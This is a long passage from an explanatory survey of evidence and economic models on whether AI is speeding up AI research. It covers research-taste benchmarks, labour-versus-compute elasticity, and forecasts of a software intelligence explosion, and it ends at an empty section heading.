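But labs would favour coding even if they had no interest in automating research. Ho notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs that pay roughly half as much. The early lead in coding is therefore weak evidence about the labs' motives, but it still means results in other jobs understate what AI can do in the coding parts of research.

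In addition, lack of effort explains a lag only in skills that labs know how to train. According to the post, nobody really knows how to train research taste or the ability to generate ideas. The post suggests that labs concentrate on narrower jobs, such as turning instructions into code, monitoring experiments and spotting odd results. A lab can record its own researchers doing these jobs and train a model to imitate them. AI could then speed up research well before it could complete a project alone, so weak results on whole research projects don't rule out a large researcher uplift.

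### Ordinary tasks compared with research tasks

AI now does extremely well on professional tasks with clear instructions, such as those in GDPval. It has done much worse on tests closer to paid work. When the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built from real freelance projects, appeared in October 2025, the best agent at the time completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported in June that agents still rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark.

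Tests of AI research show a similar split between clear and vague tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a person needs for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

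METR also included research tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI in one task, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing tests is part of AI research, so the first failure is direct evidence of a weakness there.

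#### TasteVal

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests research taste, or skill in choosing experiments, separately from coding ability. The person or model being tested proposes an experiment, then a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. This cycle repeats, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of running time on one H100 chip.

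The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. If that attempt needs 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

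Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly. Relative to the expert's, it has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows towards the end, so a slightly better researcher may match the expert's final score in far less time without going far beyond it. The recent acceleration is therefore in how efficiently AI reaches a human standard, and is weaker evidence of how soon it will make discoveries that people could not.

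Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the AI solutions. None contained a newly invented component, and most of the stronger ones combined published methods. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so this is weak evidence that AI lacks originality. The tasks may not have required an invention, or 40 chip-hours may have been too few to develop one.

The models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, because the process is partly random. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured this variation first, then ignored improvements smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

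### Whether research benchmarks overstate AI's ability

TasteVal's tasks are much tidier than most research at a lab. The model is told how its work will be scored, can usually get a score in under ten minutes, and never has to decide which problem is worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that these features may make AI look better than it is.

They tested one of them by hiding the scoring method and the scores in four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the scores visible. Still, the best estimate is that clear scoring doubles AI's apparent advantage. Both models lost a similar share, so there is no reason here to think that AI is improving more slowly on vaguer problems.

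In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap. He compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

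Errors in timing the human testers probably can't explain a gap as large as the one Naam found. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in those times could move METR's task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that their doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Most of the gap more likely comes from the tasks themselves, since everyday work at a lab is messier than a benchmark. The same problem appeared earlier in METR's 2025 trial, where software developers worked more slowly with AI even though it did well on coding tests.

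AI's ideas for new research are weaker still. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with what researchers in four fields went on to publish. The models' ideas matched published ones only 18 percent as well as human researchers' ideas did. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, AI's fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success, and the AI proposals that no human paper shared did worst. This suggests that the low match did not come from good ideas that people had overlooked. The models could find the topics that a field was working on but rarely produced a workable plan. Similarly, the agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues chose promising directions and then abandoned them.

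These results partly support the argument that weakness in ordinary work carries over to AI research. AI does well at both office work and research when somebody has defined the task and can check the answer, and badly otherwise. Its difficulty with vague office tasks is therefore a reason to expect it to struggle with choosing research problems, but not with improving a training recipe against a known score.

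How much this would slow a lab depends on how much of its progress comes from work with a clear score. O'Neill distinguishes "automated research", which has a measurable goal, from open-ended science, in which researchers don't know the goal beforehand. His example of open-ended science is the origin of OpenAI's GPT models. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train models to predict the next piece of text. No existing score would have led a lab to make that switch.

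O'Neill, Schulman and Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, take these weaknesses seriously, yet all three found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years.

### How far flat productivity should move a forecast

Flat productivity is less direct evidence than any of these tests, because slow adoption can keep it flat even if AI is capable. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis even odds, and believes that productivity would look flat with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then reduces to

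new probability = probability of flat data if true ÷ (probability of flat data if true + 0.95)

If broad automation were already under way, it should show up in national figures, so we assume the probability of flat data would be only 0.2. Given flat data, the probability that broad automation is under way becomes 0.2 ÷ 1.15, or 17 percent.

Frontier labs are too small to move the national figures much, so flat data would still be likely if research automation were near. If that likelihood is 0.8, the new probability that research automation is near is 0.8 ÷ 1.75, or 46 percent. The same statistics lower the forecast for broad automation by 33 percentage points and the forecast for research automation by only 4.

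The second result assumes that the two kinds of success are only loosely connected. Suppose flat data depend only on broad automation, with a probability of 0.2 if it is under way and 0.95 if it is not. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that broad automation is under way, given that research automation is near, gets the figure of 0.8 used above:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.8

If the connection is strong and that chance is 90 percent, the probability of flat data falls to

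0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.275

If research automation is not near, the probability of flat productivity stays at 0.95, assuming that broad automation would not be under way either. The probability that research automation is near then becomes 0.275 ÷ 1.225, or 22 percent. With a strong connection, flat productivity lowers the forecast by 28 points instead of 4.

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI able to do research could also do most other jobs. This argument concerns what AI is able to do, but the forecast depends on how much AI is actually used outside research, so the argument doesn't justify the 90 percent figure by itself. A forecaster would also have to believe that employers put capable AI to work within months. Someone who expects adoption to take decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, should use a figure below 20 percent, and would learn almost nothing about research automation from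 a flat year.

Unlike productivity growth, AI's results in tests on real office tasks do not depend on how widely it has been adopted. If AI kept failing tasks that require judgement, such as planning a research project, even when testers gave it the right files and clear feedback, that would be a better reason to doubt that it could automate research than another year of ordinary productivity growth.

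## How faster researchers turn into faster AI progress

If AI made a lab's researchers ten times as fast, the lab's models would improve much less than ten times as fast, because experiments and training runs also need chips. The size of the shortfall depends on whether faster and better thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. The data on this are poor, and plausible assumptions lead to very different estimates.

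### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. His point became known as Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time not sped up + share of time sped up ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose human work takes 80 percent of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 20 percent. If AI makes the human work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). The speedup reaches its maximum of five times when AI does the human work instantly.

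The law applies to a fixed list of steps, and researchers with ten times as much time to think would probably change the list. They could plan each experiment more carefully, drop the least promising ones and learn more from the results. Forecasters therefore mostly use a formula in which labour can replace some of the experiments.

### Labour and experiment compute

That formula is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for many kinds of production. Applied to AI research, it reads

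rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a)

where the exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^a. There is no ceiling, but each further gain takes more labour than the last.

Ryan Greenblatt proposed exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026. With these values, doubling algorithmic progress with the same experiment compute takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)).

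Greenblatt also estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs. Doubling the overall pace without extra compute therefore requires algorithmic progress to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. The table shows how much the labour exponent affects the result.

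| Exponent on labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to double the overall pace | Overall pace if labour rises fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 2.1 times |

Labour here means how fast each person works, so a fourfold increase is a researcher uplift of 4. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because some research steps have to be done in sequence and large teams spend time coordinating. Greenblatt thinks the formula is roughly right for increases of up to about thirtyfold and is less sure beyond that.

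### Cotra's derivation of a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra (2026) ran this calculation backwards in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's report. She started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace has doubled and estimated how much faster its researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

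Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. She estimates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, assuming they normally account for between two thirds and half of progress. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

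She then estimates the increase in labour from the increase in algorithmic progress, assuming that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. This gives labour an exponent of 0.5, so the increase in labour is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, and a 2- to 3-fold increase in progress implies a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. She also assumes that AI did not lead Anthropic to add experiment compute faster than usual. Greenblatt's exponents would give a slightly lower range for labour, from 3.5 to 7.4.

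Her last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a lab has to keep adding research effort to maintain a steady pace. Before AI helped, labs added this effort through hiring and new chips. A lab that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

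An invented example shows how quickly the requirement can grow. Suppose that each time a lab doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it needs twice the research effort to keep up the same pace. Normally, both efficiency and effort double once a year. If AI triples that pace, efficiency doubles three times in a year and the effort needed rises eightfold. Hiring and chips still provide only a doubling, so AI has to provide the remaining factor of four. With an exponent of 0.5 on labour, that takes 16 times the ninefold uplift that first tripled the pace. The lab would therefore need an uplift of 18 after three months and 144 by the end of the year.

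Cotra estimates that the uplift today is perhaps 10, though she considers substantially more or less plausible. Anthropic staff have informally given a similar figure of about 12. She compares an uplift of 10 to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine new colleagues would add much less, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

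Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If algorithms supply half of progress and AI caused all of the speed-up, the required uplift ranges from about 2.6 to 25, even before ideas become harder to find. The match with staff estimates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

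### Whether chips are the real limit

Many people who have studied AI research think labour matters less than these exponents imply. Inference Magazine's early 2025 essay *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that labs have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so abundant AI labour would not speed up research enormously.

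The most extreme position on this side leaves out labour altogether. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on experiment compute and on how hard ideas have become to find. The paper makes this assumption partly to simplify the mathematics, but also treats it as plausible. It amounts to a labour exponent of zero, so even unlimited AI researchers would not speed up a lab's algorithmic progress.

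Inference Magazine reports that a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models guessed the programme would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute. Five is roughly 10^0.7, so the guess implies an exponent of 0.7 on compute and leaves 0.3 for labour, the low end of Greenblatt's range. But the guess was offhand, and some of the speedup would presumably have come from larger training runs rather than more experiments.

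AI researchers also need chips to run. Inference Magazine guesses that a lab uses about 60 percent of its compute to serve customers, 30 percent to train its next model and 10 percent for experiments. It concludes that a lab should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people, since every copy takes chips away from experiments. This conclusion holds only if extra research labour adds almost nothing to progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, moving a tenth of a lab's experiment chips to AI researchers would slow progress by about 5 percent, which a 9 percent increase in research labour would offset.

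### The elasticity of substitution

The dispute is largely about one quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour and a lab responds by using 2 percent more compute per worker, the elasticity is 2. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour without extra compute eventually adds almost nothing.

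Economists write this as

research effort = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity and w is the weight on compute. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ equals 1. Amdahl's law is the case where σ equals 0.5. The table gives the increase in research effort when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
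|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

The 0.7 in the table is an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, quotes an argument by Epoch AI that uses this figure. Epoch AI looked at other industries because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. If AI research were similar to manufacturing, no amount of AI labour could raise research effort more than about fivefold without more chips. A factory is a poor model for a lab, though, because a factory worker with a good idea usually still needs the machine.

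METR's estimate provides more direct evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which he has seen economists endorse. On those views, faster labour should make little difference unless compute also grows faster. But Davidson reads the estimate as showing that progress roughly doubled when labour accelerated and compute growth did not.

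He adds that a bottleneck could still appear later, which he had always considered the most plausible version of the argument, and the table supports this view. At ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.7 gives 2.4 times the research effort and an elasticity of 1 gives 3.2 times, a difference far too small for METR's rough estimate to detect. At a hundred times the labour, the same elasticities give 3.7 and 10 times the research effort. A lab could therefore see a large early gain from AI researchers and still hit a limit soon after.

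### Two estimates from the labs' own choices

The first attempt to measure this elasticity at AI labs produced opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared the ratio of wages to compute prices with research compute per employee. If labs use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and researchers are good substitutes.

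This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and the elasticity came out at −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

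Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as firms do when a cheaper input can replace an expensive one. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the input is experiments rather than compute, labs spent more on it as its price rose because they could not replace it.

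Neither version is clearly right. If the simpler one were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. The second version relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a lab divides its compute, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which in effect fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

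The study also has only 27 observations, its headcounts do not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, and many of its wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks leave the two results qualitatively the same, but in one check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, close to the Cobb-Douglas case. The study therefore gives little reason to abandon an elasticity near 1, but it also provides little evidence that this value would hold if labour grew a hundredfold.

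### Getting more from each experiment

A lab short of chips can try to learn more from the ones it has, most obviously by running smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu note that a lab able to predict a full-size result from a test a thousandth of the size could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Human researchers already run small experiments, so this does not by itself ease the compute bottleneck. It would help if AI were better than people at judging which small results will hold up at full size.

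AI may also choose better experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal study, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute. If a lab achieved the same saving across all its research, the effect would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's exponents, this would speed up algorithmic progress by about 45 percent with no other gain in labour. The saving would probably be smaller in a real lab, where the work is messier.

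Small experiments have a limit too, because some improvements only help much in large models. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an invented example using "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network handles each piece of text. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab testing it at small scale would see little benefit and might drop it.

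Such cases also make past algorithmic progress a misleading guide, because some of it depended on growing training runs. A lab whose compute stopped growing would lose that part. Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much, so most of the measured gain would come from new methods. He calls on the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

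### Whether Anthropic added experiments too

Davidson's and Cotra's readings of METR's report both depend on experiment compute having grown at its usual pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it did. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable, and their company has a strong incentive to give them more. He estimates that if Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to the uplift from AI, then AI caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80 percent.

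Greenblatt's exponents show why the difference is so large. To make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, a lab needs 5.3 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times the labour if compute also rises to 2.5 times that path. In the second case, the extra labour alone would have made progress about 1.66 times as fast, which is 44 percent of the total increase in speed.

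Published figures do not show which case is closer to the truth. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That increase could pay for many more experiments, but the total also includes training runs and serving customers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not answer Tadepalli, whose argument is about the chips used for experiments.

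If Tadepalli is right, AI labour is still useful but has been less powerful on its own than Cotra's tenfold figure suggests. A chip shortage would then slow a lab down more, so Tadepalli thinks his result favours regulations that restrict compute for research.

### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Greenblatt worked out his exponents in response to Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain in productivity, which appeared in the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the figure as the median answer of 130 research employees asked how much more output they produced with the model than without AI.

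Greenblatt did not believe that people who say AI has made them four times as productive have a researcher uplift of 4, which would require AI to be as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. These people may mean that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI, but they might never have done many of those tasks without it. In April, Greenblatt guessed that the uplift was about 1.55, which by his formula makes overall AI progress less than 20 percent faster.

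But he wrote that if the uplift really were 4, he would expect advanced AI far sooner. His median date for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away, or from roughly April 2030 to August 2027. His median for a later milestone, which he calls AI R&D parity, would move from five years away to 2.5. He would make this change mostly because an uplift of 4 would suggest that AI was already much closer to doing the whole job than he had thought, and only a little because the uplift would speed up progress.

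He also disputed Anthropic's statement that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it was observing. By his formula, an uplift of 40 would make the overall pace more than five times as fast. Anthropic's figure would require a labour exponent of only about 0.25, below even his pessimistic value. He suspected that the company was relying on an unpublished model of its own that was much less cautious than the public ones, unless it was treating its survey number as something other than a true uplift. He said the AI Futures Project's model put the uplift needed to double the pace at about 8.

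Lifland and colleagues stress that the 1.7-fold speed-up in overall pace that they infer from METR's report is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Greenblatt's numbers, a speed-up that large requires employees to be about 3.7 times as productive, close to the level that he said in April would radically shorten his timelines. If extra experiment compute caused part of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues, the true productivity gain is lower and the case for such short timelines is weaker.

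## Whether the acceleration would sustain itself, and how far the economy would lag

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Better models make researchers faster, which helps them build even better models, but each discovery leaves harder ones to make. If AI improves faster than research gets harder, each round of progress will take less time than the one before. Otherwise, automation will speed up the labs at first, but the effect will gradually fade.

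### When progress speeds itself up

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a condition that Eth and Davidson examined earlier that year. The condition depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency doubles when a lab can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research as much.

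Suppose AI does all the research and the lab gets no new chips. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. But the last doubling also gave the lab twice as many AI researchers, who get through that research in half the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings take if the first takes a month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

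| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 53 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.4 months |

If r stayed at 1.5, the equations would give infinite progress in under five months. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that software has a ceiling, 6 to 16 tenfold improvements above the first AI that can automate research, and lower r as software approaches it.

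The simple formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work and compete for the same chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this in their middle assumptions by multiplying the exponent by 0.3. Each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last when r is 1.5, and 1.09 times as long when r is 0.7. Progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but it speeds up or slows down much more gradually.

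### What r might be

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That gives a roughly 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. They start from a measurement of image-recognition software and adjust it several times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
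| Fine-tuning and better tools improve models after their initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns to research get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments rest heavily on judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the adjustment for fine-tuning and tools, r would be about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

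In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields, but very uncertain. Counting a field's papers misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision.

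They also estimated r using OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power. In continuously compounded rates, spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing power a weight of two thirds, so total research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of roughly 0.96.

During those years, computing power and staff grew together. If the lab stopped adding chips, only labour, which makes up a third of the input, would keep growing. Ho and Whitfill would therefore divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1.

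Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the same reason. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the lab's best model, and that labs have not been able to run more of them over time because the models have grown too. If they cut r by two thirds and kept their other adjustments, it would be about 0.5. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much labs need additional chips to make discoveries, which is also why estimates of the elasticity of substitution differ so much.

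Both estimates also apply a standard growth model far outside its intended conditions. Economists designed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, but an automated lab might increase its effort a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Until someone runs such experiments, r could easily be above or below 1.

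An r below 1 would still allow a large burst of progress. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would initially progress 8 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. In their simulations, which hold computing power fixed, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of ordinary AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years of ordinary progress. Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in the exact numbers. If METR is right about Anthropic, part of the initial jump has already happened.

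### How the AI Futures Model forecasts

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides a lab's progress into three stages. AI takes over coding, then develops research taste until it matches the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without their help. The model runs many simulations with different assumptions, some based on data and others on intuition.

Davidson and Houlden focus mainly on software efficiency, whereas the AI Futures Model is centered on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. Its fastest simulations require AI's research taste to improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and the lab needs more chips to reach superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that a lab would go from an Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance within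 three. The model's own estimates were 26 and 43 percent. He raised the three-year figure mainly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

The model originally dated the AC by extrapolating METR's time horizons. It was unclear what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, so in August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an AC would give an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes uplift minus 1 about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028. In the full model the doublings get faster as AI takes over more coding tasks, which may help explain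 why Kokotajlo's own median date for the AC was six months earlier.

The timeline depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo thought uplift could be as low as 1.04, and from there the same trend takes about 44 months. The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys, corrected for the unusually large jump with Mythos, suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the AC forward to late 2027.

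### The forecasts of November 2026

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used several other methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
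| Each extra point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates support each other less than they seem to, because most of the methods depend on information from Anthropic. If the company's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's doubling is too high, several of the dates would shift together. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that r is high enough for software improvements alone to keep progress accelerating, which is the point in dispute.

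Another weakness of the February date is that it relies only on a few simulations that were unlikely under the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the acceleration since November had been slower than in most of the simulations that matched November alone.

They looked for changes to the model's assumptions and structure that could explain its error, but their analysis was very preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The explanation matters most for what happens after a SAR. If AI sped up research sooner than expected because automating coding helps more than they had thought, the later stages might go no faster than previously forecast. If the cause was faster improvement in research taste, the later stages would probably speed up too.

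Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by as much as the fictional lab in *AI 2027* achieves five months later, which would put events ahead of the scenario's schedule. But Naam finds that the scenario's projected task lengths are more than 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. Both findings can be true if researchers mostly give AI short tasks.

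Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that if better internal models were already the main source of progress, a lab with weaker ones should fall further behind. Google DeepMind seemed to be such a lab in mid-2026, but its public models have since caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He accepts that a gap between the labs' unreleased models probably remains.

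### What could slow the process down

Labs may have to train new models from scratch to use some of their discoveries. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note that Forethought released in 2025, estimates that retraining would make a period of rapid software progress last about three times as long if training runs initially took 100 days, and about twice as long if they took 30. Unless the other assumptions were extreme, the period would last more than ten months if runs started at 100 days and more than seven if they started at 30. A lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs, since software four times as efficient could train an equally good model in a quarter of the time. The need to retrain is therefore a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would follow automated research within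 weeks, though it is only weak evidence against progress accelerating.

A shortage of chips could have a larger effect. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Tadepalli calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its usual trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. If Anthropic did add experiments faster than usual, as he suspects, part of its speed-up came from extra spending, and sustaining it would take more money as well as better models.

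AI may also need information that a lab doesn't have. Tadepalli notes that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. Going from a SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could require data from hospitals, law firms and other workplaces. A lab might need millions of records of people doing each job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought investigated this objection and concluded that data shortages probably would not stop progress from accelerating. Even so, a lab that needed such records would have a strong reason to deploy its AI in other companies before building a TED-AI.

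### How long the economy would lag

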